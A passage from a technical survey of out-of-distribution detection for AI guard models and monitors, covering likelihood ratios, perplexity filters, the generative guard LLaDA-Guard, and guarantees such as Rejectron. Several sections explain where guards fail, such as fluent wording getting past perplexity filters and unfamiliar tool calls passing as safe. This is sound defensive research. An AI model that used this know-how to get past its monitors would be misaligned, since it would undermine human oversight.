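Raw likelihood ranks the house numbers as the most familiar images because the model needs the fewest bits for them. But the compressor also needs few bits for them. Relative to the compressor, the model saves 1.07 bits per dimension on photographs and only 0.80 on house numbers, so S correctly ranks the house numbers as less familiar. S does worse than raw likelihood on faces, however, because it ranks them as slightly more familiar than photographs, while raw likelihood correctly ranks them as less familiar.

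According to Serrà and colleagues, one can call an input unfamiliar when S is above zero, meaning that the compressor predicts the input better than the model does. All three averages here are below zero, so that rule would accept most of the house numbers as familiar. A threshold taken from the scores of familiar images would work better.

In Serrà and colleagues' own tests with Glow and FLIF, the AUROC rose from 0.08 to 0.95 on house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.86 on faces. The better result for faces may come from differences in the models or in how the two groups prepared the images. The choice of compressor can matter a lot. With a Glow model trained on images of clothing, S detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.997 using FLIF, 0.84 using PNG and 0.49 using JPEG2000. Choosing the compressor that makes the smallest files would have worked well here, since that was almost always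 FLIF.

### Testing for typical likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the typical-set explanation into a test that rejects unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. For a batch of M inputs, the test computes

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H |

where the developer estimates the entropy H by averaging −log p(x) over the training data. To set the threshold, the developer draws many random batches of M inputs from held-out familiar data, computes the same quantity for each batch, and takes the 99th percentile. The test needs neither a second model nor outliers.

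The test needs batches because the likelihoods of individual inputs vary widely. Suppose familiar images average 3.46 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6, and house numbers average 2.39. A typical house number is then 1.8 standard deviations from the familiar average, a distance that is not rare among familiar images. The average of ten familiar images has a standard deviation of only 0.19, so a typical average of ten house numbers is 5.6 standard deviations away. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

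A guard usually has to judge one message at a time. It could pool an agent's last ten tool calls, but one dangerous call among nine routine ones would barely change the average. Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided test on single images, also with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.85 on house numbers but 0.46 on faces, below raw likelihood's 0.62.

Larger batches don't help if the unfamiliar data have the same average likelihood as the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR photographs an average likelihood closer to that of the training faces than it gave new faces. A PixelCNN trained on clothing had the same problem with pictures of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of the 25-picture batches.

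### Giving the model several clusters

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, change the model instead of the score. A flow normally maps all its training data to one Gaussian. If the data form separate clusters, a smooth invertible map can't split a single Gaussian completely, so some high density remains in the gaps between clusters, where unfamiliar inputs may lie. Kamoi and Kobayashi replace the Gaussian with a fixed mixture

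p(z) = (1/K) × (p₁(z) + … + p_K(z))

whose K components are far apart. Before training, the developer assigns each training image to a component, using labels or a clustering algorithm.

In a two-dimensional example with two clusters, a flow with one Gaussian gave familiar points an average log-likelihood of −3.3 and unfamiliar points between the clusters an average of −4.9. With two Gaussians, the average for the unfamiliar points fell to −40.1. With two Gaussians, models trained only on images of trousers and sneakers also gave handwritten digits a lower likelihood than clothing.

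The method doesn't scale well. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on a few classes at a time because a full dataset would need many clusters. Even a single CIFAR-10 class was too varied, so they split each of two classes into four clusters and kept one cluster from each. With Glow, the improvement on house numbers was still limited. A chat guard's training texts cover many more subjects, so a developer would also struggle to choose the clusters.

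### Adding local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues keep the likelihood threshold and add a second one. Their detector accepts an input only if

log p(x) ≥ a and d(x) ≥ b

where d(x) is the model's local intrinsic dimension at x. For a flow, they estimate it by counting the independent directions in which a small change to z noticeably changes the image. They use the training data to set the cutoff for "noticeably". The second condition is meant to reject inputs such as house numbers.

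They also ran several other repairs on the same flow, and compared reconstruction error from a diffusion model (explained below). The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 model, house numbers | CIFAR-10 model, faces | House-number model, CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Ratio to a background model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Complexity correction | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
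| Likelihood and dimension | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Diffusion reconstruction error | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

Raw likelihood does well in the last column, and two of the repairs make the result worse. A model of house numbers gives photographs a low likelihood partly because they are complex, and subtracting their large compressed size removes some of that signal. So a developer who doesn't know whether future inputs will be simpler or more complex than the training data can't be sure the correction will help. The background ratio also failed on house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model, although Ren and colleagues had reported 0.93 for that case with a PixelCNN. Its success therefore seems to depend on the type of model.

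The dimension method's reported figures somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice. With two thresholds, many pairs (a, b) give the same false-positive rate, and Kamkari and colleagues compute AUROC using whichever pair catches the most outliers at each rate. Since one option is to ignore the dimension, the result can't be worse than raw likelihood. A developer who accepts 5% false alarms has to divide them between the two thresholds without seeing the outliers. The method needs no second model, but the current version works only for flows and diffusion models.

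*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a complexity-corrected ratio to diffusion models and reports results comparable to those of the best generative methods at the time. Kamkari and colleagues' adaptation of the method had an AUROC of 0.83 at detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.33 when the datasets were swapped.

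### Restoring a noisy image

Diffusion models also allow a score that doesn't use likelihood. The method in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) adds noise to an image, has the model restore it, and measures the error at a range of noise levels. At one level, the average squared error is

E ‖D(αx + βε) − x‖²

where D is the denoiser, ε is random noise, and α and β set how much of the image and the noise to mix. The average is over the noise. The method assumes that a model restores familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones.

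*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that detecting unfamiliar data by denoising error can fail even with a perfect denoiser. The average error on unfamiliar data minus the average error on familiar data is the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second measures how much harder the unfamiliar data are to restore. If they are easier to restore, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first, much as low entropy can outweigh a poor fit in the average log-likelihood.

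Suppose familiar data are equally likely to be −1 or 1, and unfamiliar data are always 0. Heavy noise hides whether a familiar point was −1 or 1, so the denoiser's best estimate is close to 0. The squared error is then about 1 for familiar data and close to 0 for unfamiliar data, the reverse of what a detector needs. Under light noise, the denoiser restores −1 and 1 almost perfectly but moves 0 to one of them, so unfamiliar data have the larger error, as they should.

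On twelve pairs of image datasets, Javid and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.82 for reconstruction error, compared with 0.70 for the typicality test and 0.58 for the complexity correction. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, reconstruction error detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.94. With a model trained on CIFAR-100, it detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. That pair may be an unfair test, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the two datasets share some classes.

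DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of how much the denoiser's internal activations change when the input changes slightly. In the example above, a small change near 0 can switch the estimate from −1 to 1, so the response is strong there. DUO's average AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier method, but it reached only 0.54 on faces under the CIFAR-100 model. It needs no outliers or second model, because the developer chooses its settings using familiar images and rotated or flipped copies of them. It runs the network about 200 times per image, which takes 0.28 seconds on a data-centre chip.

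### Perplexity

For text, the likelihood comes from a language model, which gives each *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The likelihood of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, so it falls with every token. A long, ordinary message therefore has a lower likelihood than a short string of gibberish. *Perplexity* adjusts for length by averaging over the n tokens:

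exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the probabilities have a geometric mean of 1/20.

Length still matters when only part of a text is strange. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average −log p of 2, which gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a prompt also contains 20 garbled tokens with an average of 10. If the prompt has 40 tokens in all, its perplexity is about 400. If it has 1,000, its perplexity is only 8.7, too close to normal for a threshold to be useful. Using the highest average over any short window would help, as it did for the Gemini probes.

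Repetition lowers perplexity. If a 20-token sentence appears 50 times in a row, a language model can predict nearly every token after the first copy. With an average −log p per token of 3 in the first copy and 0.05 in the rest, the perplexity is about 1.1. Only a two-sided test would flag such a text, which is like the single-coloured images that had high likelihoods under Glow. Legal boilerplate also lowers perplexity, while slang, misspellings and rare names raise it.

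Perplexity also depends on the language model's training data, which may be very different from the guard's. A general-purpose model trained on a lot of computer code can easily predict the brackets and field names in a tool call. The call that drops a customer table might therefore have a lower perplexity than an ordinary chat message, even though the guard was never trained on tool calls. To detect texts unlike the guard's training texts, the developer would have to train a language model on those training texts.

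### New styles and new subjects

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares language-model likelihood with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. It distinguishes a *background shift*, such as a change of style or genre, from a *semantic shift*, a change in the content that the labels describe. Likelihood was consistently better at detecting background shifts, and classifier confidence was better at detecting semantic shifts. Both generally failed on challenge datasets, which are designed to be hard for classifiers.

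The paper didn't test guards, but the same difference probably applies to them. A familiar request rewritten as a tool call is mostly a background shift, whereas a new kind of fraud described in ordinary chat is a semantic shift, and few of its tokens reveal the new subject. Suppose a question about gambling has 30 tokens, and four of them have a −log p that is 3 higher than usual because the training texts never mentioned gambling. That adds 0.4 to the average and raises the perplexity from 20 to about 30. One long, unusual surname in a harmless message could raise it as much.

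A likelihood ratio can remove some of this variation. The developer fine-tunes a general language model on the guard's training texts and subtracts the original model's −log p from the fine-tuned model's. The original model replaces Ren and colleagues' background model, so the developer has no damage rate to tune. The numbers below are invented totals for whole texts.

| Text | −log p, fine-tuned | −log p, original | Difference |
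|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a cake recipe | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| The same request with a rare surname | 80 | 95 | −15 |
| Question about gambling | 70 | 73 | −3 |

On its own, the fine-tuned model ranks the text with the surname as the most unfamiliar. Both models give the surname the same low probability, so it cancels out of the difference, which is highest for the gambling question. In Le Lan and Dinh's terms, using this score means assuming that new inputs will resemble general web text, which is a far better guess than random characters. But if fine-tuning mainly teaches the model the style of the training chats, a harmless message in another style will also get a high score. The modest results on DNA are another reason for caution, because new harms differ from permitted requests in subtle ways, just as new bacteria differ from known ones.

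### Filtering prompts

Some prompt filters block or defer any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. These filters are well suited to catching attacks that add random characters to a request or encode it in Base64. They would also flag some harmless inputs, such as encoded files, passwords and messages in languages the model has rarely seen.

The filter does little to catch a new harm described in fluent language. "Which chess apps accept players under 18?" and "Which casino apps accept players under 18?" should have similar perplexities, because the words are common and the grammar is the same. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a harmful request can have predictable wording. Attackers can also choose fluent wording to get past the filter.

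Perplexity could still help decide what to defer. The developer could send garbled texts to a stronger judge regardless of how confident the guard is, and use other signals for fluent ones. The perplexity threshold should differ by language and format, or the judge will mostly receive ordinary code and messages in less common languages.

For reward models, reinforcement learning often provides a likelihood ratio at no extra cost. The usual penalty for moving away from the original language model uses

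log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

where π is the language model in training and π₀ is the original. A high value means that training has made response y much more probable. If the reward model learned from the original model's responses, y is then likely to be less familiar to it, and the developer could drop the reward instead of only subtracting a penalty. But like Miao and colleagues' distance score, the ratio would miss exploits that were already common before training.

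## Do generative classifiers make better guard models?

The repairs in the previous section use likelihood to judge whether an input is familiar. A *generative classifier* uses it to choose the label. It models how probable the text x is under each label, and Bayes' rule turns the results into a verdict:

p(unsafe | x) = p(x | unsafe) p(unsafe) / [p(x | unsafe) p(unsafe) + p(x | safe) p(safe)]

Most guards are *discriminative classifiers*, which learn p(unsafe | x) directly. Statisticians have compared them with generative classifiers since the 1970s. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic result that, for simple models, generative classifiers learn faster from few examples, while discriminative ones end up more accurate.

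*Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, a generative guard. The paper argues that training a model to predict the whole text, rather than a single verdict word, prevents it from relying on a few telltale phrases.

### Scoring a text under two labels

LLaDA-Guard is a fine-tuned version of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). LLaDA is a *masked diffusion* model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions using the text on both sides, whereas most language models predict each token from the ones before it.

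To judge a prompt, the guard hides a random 15% of the tokens, adds the label "unsafe", and records the log-probability of each hidden token. It then does the same with the label "safe". The estimated log-likelihood under label y is

ℓ(y) = (1/K) Σₖ (n/nₖ) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens, y)

where K is the number of random masks (three by default), n is the number of tokens in the prompt, nₖ is the number hidden by mask k, and the inner sum runs over those hidden tokens. The score is s = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe), and the probability of "unsafe" is σ(s).

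Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens and one mask hides six of them. The hidden tokens' log-probabilities add up to −15.0 under "unsafe" and −15.3 under "safe". Multiplying by 40/6 gives −100 and −102, so s is 2 and the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88. This verdict comes from a difference of 0.3 over six tokens, so it can depend on which tokens the mask hides. Even with three masks, about 61% of the tokens are never hidden and serve only as context. The researchers found that using several masks instead of one improved calibration.

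The formula σ(s) assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, Bayes' rule requires subtracting 9.2 from s, so a score of 5 means a 1.5% chance of harm instead of 99.3%. A discriminative guard trained on balanced data needs the same correction.

ℓ is not strictly a log-likelihood. Nie and colleagues' formula gives a bound on the log-likelihood if the number of hidden tokens varies at random between one and all of them, but LLaDA-Guard always hides 15%. So Bayes' rule alone doesn't guarantee that σ(s) is a sound probability, and training has to make it one.

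### A loss with two parts

For each training example, the loss is

−log p(correct label) − λ ℓ(correct label)

where p(correct label) is σ(s) for an unsafe text and σ(−s) for a safe one. The first part is the same cross-entropy that discriminative guards minimise. It depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods, so both could be very low. The second part, weighted by λ, raises the likelihood of the text under its correct label.

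The second part of the loss alone would train the model only weakly to use the label. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) explains why. With two labels, a model that ignores the label loses at most log 2, or 0.69, in average log-likelihood per text, while the text accounts for hundreds. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, a model trained only on likelihood classified 57% of the images correctly, and adding a classification loss raised this to 83%. LLaDA-Guard is therefore partly a discriminative classifier, and its good calibration could come from either part of the loss.

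The researchers trained it on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and another public collection, Aegis 2.0. Training took less than seven hours on one chip. For comparison, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million examples.

### Results on held-out benchmarks

The paper compares LLaDA-Guard with twelve other guards on three sets of prompts and three sets of responses. The table gives average F1 scores and areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones over all thresholds. The calibration average also includes PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The last column gives the share of those prompts that each guard accepted.

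| Guard | F1 | Precision-recall area | Calibration error | PHTest prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.91 | 92.66 | 0.0875 | 88% |
| WildGuard | 84.83 | 92.73 | 0.1091 | 77% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 82.75 | 94.06 | 0.1384 | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.05 | 87.34 | 0.0951 | 95% |

LLaDA-Guard's lead in F1 is too small to be meaningful, and Qwen3Guard ranks texts better. Overall, LLaDA-Guard is much better calibrated than Qwen3Guard but only slightly better than Llama Guard 3, a discriminative guard. On OpenAI's moderation data, its calibration error was 16%, compared with 7% for Llama Guard 3. LLaDA-Guard stands out for being both accurate and well calibrated, since Llama Guard 3 is less accurate.

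The comparison with Qwen3Guard also depends on how its third label, "controversial", is counted. Strict mode counts it as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The LLaDA-Guard researchers used strict mode throughout. According to the Qwen Team's report, switching to loose mode raises Qwen3Guard's F1 score from 69% to 83% on ToxicChat and from 69% to 81% on OpenAI's moderation data. LLaDA-Guard scored 78% and 75% on these sets. Some of Qwen3Guard's calibration error probably also comes from a mismatch between strict mode and the datasets' definitions of harm.

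The "controversial" label resembles abstention, but it marks texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe rather than unfamiliar ones. To create it, the Qwen Team trained a stricter and a more permissive model on half of the data and had both label the other half. Texts on which they disagreed became "controversial". An unfamiliar tool call stays "safe" if both models confidently label it safe.

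LLaDA-Guard did better than most guards at judging a response separately from its prompt. When it judges a response, it hides only tokens of the response and keeps the prompt visible. The researchers attached 250 safe responses first to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones. Switching to unsafe prompts raised the share of flagged responses by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 42 for Qwen3Guard. But the share rose by less than half a point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, two discriminative guards that use separate instructions for judging responses. Clearer instructions may therefore fix this problem without a generative model.

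### How much the generative objective contributes

LLaDA-Guard differs from the other guards in its base model and training data as well as its objective. To separate these effects, the researchers had the finished LLaDA-Guard fill in a hidden verdict word after the text, as an ordinary guard would. Over five datasets, the average F1 score was 79.2% with this method and 83.3% with the two-label comparison. (The paper prints the second average as 86.0%, which doesn't match its reported gain of 4.1 points.) The comparison raised F1 by 8 to 9 points on the two response datasets but by less than 2 on the three prompt datasets.

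The ablation doesn't show that generative training makes a better guard, because both methods used the same weights. The researchers had trained those weights to reconstruct prompts and responses, which put the verdict method at a disadvantage. A fairer test would be to train a second copy of LLaDA to predict the verdict from the same 40,000 examples. The researchers also give no calibration figures for the ablation, so we can't use it to explain the guard's main advantage.

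*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) ran a cleaner test on a related task. It trained small transformers from scratch on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of some demographic groups correlate with toxicity. The generative and discriminative versions had the same architecture, but the generative version learned to predict the comment from the label, while the discriminative version learned to predict the label from the comment. *Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on the subgroup of comments where it does worst, and it is low when the classifier relies on the correlation.

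| Training objective | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict the comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Predict the comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The middle row shows that learning to predict text isn't enough to avoid the shortcut. The gain came only when the model had to predict the comment from its label. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training signal. Once a discriminative classifier can label most comments correctly by a shortcut, its loss on them is close to zero and it learns little more from them. The generative classifier still has to predict the words in every comment, so it keeps learning from them.

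However, the overall error rate more than doubled, from 8.6% to 20.2%. A different discriminative network, trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.1% and an overall accuracy of 90.1%, which is probably a better trade-off for a guard. Generative classifiers had the best accuracy under distribution shift on the paper's four image benchmarks, and on three of them they were also the most accurate on data like the training data. The paper concludes that neither type is always better. In a simulation, the generative classifier avoided the shortcut when the genuine feature predicted the label reliably, but did worse than the discriminative one when that feature was noisy. The genuine feature may well be noisy for a guard, because whether a text is harmful often depends on intent and context.

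Other evidence on text is less favourable to generative classifiers. Kasa and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer from scratch on nine text datasets. When trained on all the data, a discriminative classifier was more accurate than a generative one that predicts tokens from left to right. It was also less affected by random changes to the words, and on a sentiment task it was well calibrated however much training data it had. At the largest size tested, a diffusion model was the least affected by random changes. This is mildly encouraging for LLaDA-Guard, although the diffusion model in the study filled in a hidden label instead of comparing two likelihoods.

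Reward models are another counterexample. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models that score a response from its token probabilities with ones that score it from the language model's internal activations. Even with the same data, loss and language model, those using token probabilities relied more on superficial features of the wording and often generalised worse. The result shows that scoring every token doesn't by itself prevent shortcuts, although these models don't compare two labels.

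### When neither label fits

Suppose familiar texts of 100 tokens have log-likelihoods of about −200 under their correct label, and an unfamiliar text of the same length scores −900 under "unsafe" and −905 under "safe".

| Text | Under "unsafe" | Under "safe" | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unsafe | −200 | −205 | 99.3% |
| Familiar and ambiguous | −200 | −200 | 50% |
| Unfamiliar | −900 | −905 | 99.3% |

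The unfamiliar text is very unlikely under both labels, but the guard is as confident about it as about the first text. Subtracting the log-likelihoods discards how unlikely the text is overall, as does a softmax over two verdict words. A small bias in the model could produce the difference of 5, which is only 0.05 per token. Training corrects such biases on familiar texts, but on an unfamiliar text they can add up over many tokens, so a longer text may get a more confident verdict for no good reason.

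Unlike an ordinary guard, a generative classifier computes both likelihoods before it classifies an input, so a developer can keep them. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues point out in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) that these likelihoods can show whether an input fits both classes or neither. If the labels are equally common, the unfamiliar text has an overall log-likelihood of about −900.7, far below the usual −200, so the guard could abstain. But this check again relies on absolute likelihood, so an unfamiliar tool call that is easy to predict could still pass as familiar.

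In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) tried this on requests to voice assistants. Their generative classifier sorted requests by purpose, such as setting an alarm, and they used its total likelihood over all classes as a novelty score. On requests that people had written to fall outside the assistant's functions, this score had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for the softmax confidence of a discriminative classifier. The softmax was a weak baseline here, since another score based on the same classifier's probabilities reached 0.96. When the unfamiliar requests came from purposes left out of training, the softmax did better, with 0.94 compared with 0.85 for the likelihood. Dividing the likelihood by that of a background model, trained on requests with randomly replaced words, raised the generative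 classifier's AUROC to 0.98 on the first test and 0.96 on the second.

Those requests were about seven words long and came from a few narrow subjects, so a guard model's task is harder. Fetaya and colleagues found that likelihood can fail to flag even inputs that mix two known classes. They blended pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes, and every blend passed a likelihood threshold that rejected 21% of the real test photographs. A text that mixes features of safe and unsafe examples might also pass.

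Training for better verdicts can also make the likelihoods less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Mackowiak and colleagues varied the weight of the classification loss in an ImageNet model and used a typicality test to detect blurred, noisy and otherwise altered photographs. The test's AUROC was 0.74 with a low weight and 0.56 with a high one. With the classification loss alone, it fell to 0.44, while accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 72% to 76%. λ sets a similar balance in LLaDA-Guard's loss, so the λ that gives the best verdicts may not give the best novelty score.

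The LLaDA-Guard paper tests neither abstention nor novelty detection. Its closest test counts wrong verdicts given with over 90% confidence, which LLaDA-Guard gave less often than the other leading guards. This suggests that a confidence threshold would catch more of its errors than of theirs, but only on English prompts and responses like those in the benchmarks. A developer who wanted a novelty score could use the likelihood ratio from the previous section, with the original LLaDA as the background model. This would add three passes through the model per text to the six that LLaDA-Guard already needs, while an ordinary guard needs only one.

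## What can be guaranteed when inputs are arbitrary or chosen by an adversary?

Every novelty score relies on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like. For example, a likelihood ratio with the original LLaDA as the background model relies on them resembling ordinary web text. New inputs may not fit the assumption, especially when an attacker writes them, so some theorists have asked what a classifier can guarantee without assuming anything about unfamiliar inputs.

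### No detector is best against everything

Suppose half of a guard's familiar messages are recipes and half are homework questions. One attacker disguises harmful requests as recipes so well that no detector can tell them from real ones, and another does the same with homework questions. A detector that ranks recipes as more novel than homework questions has an AUROC of 0.75 against the first attacker and 0.25 against the second. A detector that ranks both kinds equally scores 0.5 against each. Every detector averages 0.5 over the two attackers, so a developer can beat that average only by knowing which attacker to expect.

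Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove a general version of this, extending results they first published in 2022. They call detection *learnable* if some method gets as close as one likes to the best achievable error as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. The method sees only familiar data and doesn't know what share of later inputs, α, will be unfamiliar. For a given pair, detection is learnable only if

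min R_α = (1 − α) × min R_in + α × min R_out

for every α. R_in is the error on familiar inputs, R_out the error on unfamiliar ones, and R_α their weighted average. Each minimum is over all the detectors the method can choose from. In other words, one detector must do as well on both kinds of input as two specialists would.

This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar messages overlap. Suppose each message has a single feature, spread evenly from 0 to 2 for familiar messages and from 1 to 3 for unfamiliar ones. Accepting everything makes no errors on familiar messages, and rejecting everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single detector has to accept or reject messages between 1 and 2, where both kinds occur, so it will make errors on at least one kind.

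| Share of unfamiliar messages | Error if the detector accepts the overlap | Error if it rejects the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training data look the same in both rows, so more of them can't help the developer choose.

Even when the two distributions don't overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for many common types of detector, because the space between training examples could belong to either distribution. For detectors based on ordinary neural networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, detection becomes learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A guard technically meets this condition, since its prompts have a maximum length and a fixed vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens, so a method that needs nearly all the familiar ones in its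 training data is no use.

A gap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs helps much more. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies a cautious rule that accepts an input only if no allowed unfamiliar distribution could have produced it. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones, the rule accepts everything within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. If the familiar inputs also fit in a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

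This helps with far-OOD inputs, which Fang and colleagues define by such a gap. They leave near-OOD detection open because some near-OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones. A guard faces the same difficulty with a new harm written in ordinary language. The questions about chess apps and casino apps differ by one word, and a developer cannot know τ in advance.

### Looking at the test inputs first

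Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) obtained a positive result in *Beyond Perturbations* by changing both the goal and the information available. Their classifier must make few errors on the inputs it answers, wherever they come from, and rarely reject ordinary ones, but it doesn't have to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject.

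Without such a batch, an attacker needs to find only one harmful prompt that the guard confidently classifies as safe, and can then send it thousands of times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, and only the number of near-identical prompts is suspicious.

Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q any other distribution. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly is at most 2ε, and the share from P that it rejects is at most ε, where

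ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the set of rules the learner considers, the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d is one more than the number of features. The next table applies the formula to a linear probe with δ = 0.05.

| Features | n | Limit on rejections from P | Limit on errors on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
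| 9 | 1 million | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 4,096 | 1 million | 69% | no useful limit |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 2.6% | 5.3% |

The theorem limits rejections on P, not Q, because if every input in a batch is strange, it may be right to reject them all. The rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If new tool calls replace a tenth of the traffic, the rejection rate rises by at most ten percentage points.

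The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data in the usual way.
2. Search for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and search again among the inputs that remain.
4. Stop when no such rule exists.

Suppose h labels all tool calls safe, and another rule fits the training chats equally well but labels tool calls unsafe. If 5% of the test inputs are tool calls and ε is 1%, Rejectron rejects them. If only 0.5% are tool calls, it may accept them, because errors on them can affect at most 0.5% of the test inputs, which is below ε.

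The proof relies on the correct rule always being among those the search considers, because it agrees with h on the training data, provided h made no training errors. When the search stops, the correct rule therefore disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those that h still answers. Each round removes more than ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Since Rejectron never rejects a training example, it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error classifier needs every rule that fits the data to agree, whereas Rejectron uses only a few rules, each of which disagrees with h on many of the actual test inputs.

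A second version of the theorem covers an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and can replace any number of test inputs. Its limits are the same size, but apply to that particular batch of test inputs.

The experiments used image classifiers trained on eight lower-case letters. One test mixed ordinary letters with capitals, and the other mixed them with thousands of near-copies of letters that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, the network with a learned reject option, handled the capitals well but failed badly on the near-copies. A much simplified version of the new approach trains one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects any input that is clearly from the test set. It kept errors and rejections low in both tests, but it lacks the theorem's guarantee.

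### What a monitor would need

A monitor that must judge each message before the chatbot replies can't wait for a batch. It could build today's rejection rule from yesterday's traffic, but the guarantee would fail as soon as attackers changed their methods. The approach is better suited to monitors that review logs afterwards, such as a daily check of what a company's agents did. It also suits private messages, because no person has to read the test inputs.

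The correct labels must follow one fixed rule that the learner can represent. A change in the company's policy between training and testing violates this requirement, and so does disagreement among labellers. If the best available rule contradicts a share η of the labels in both training and test data, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

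The formula also gives no useful limit for a guard with billions of parameters, because the VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters. The search requires a routine that finds the best-fitting rule for any set of labels, and training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find that rule.

Even with a small probe, the rarity of harmful messages makes the limits hard to use. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the limit on errors must be well below 0.01% to rule out missing most of them. A developer can lower the limit on errors by accepting more rejections, since the limit on rejections is roughly proportional to d/(nε) when the limit on errors is ε. Under the fixed-batch version of the bound, holding errors to 0.001% of messages and wrongful rejections to 5% with nine features takes about 1.25 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones, and the guard could still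 miss a tenth of the harmful messages.

Reward models meet the batch requirement more easily, because during reinforcement learning the developer has a new batch of unlabelled responses at every step and can inspect it before using any scores. Noise in the preference data is the bigger problem. If the best rule contradicts 20% of the human choices, at least one of the two limits can't be lower than about 16%. None of these papers tested guards or reward models.

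### Later extensions

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's fixed price for abstaining. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data, works out the highest loss any of them could imply on the test batch, and abstains where that lowers this worst case the most. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the expected loss is at most

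c × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

With nine features, a million examples, a tenth of the traffic replaced and c = 0.2, this comes to 0.0204. Nearly all of it comes from abstaining on the replaced tenth, which might be unavoidable even for someone who knew both distributions. The second term shrinks much faster than Rejectron's limits do, because the method doesn't separately have to keep rejections on P low.

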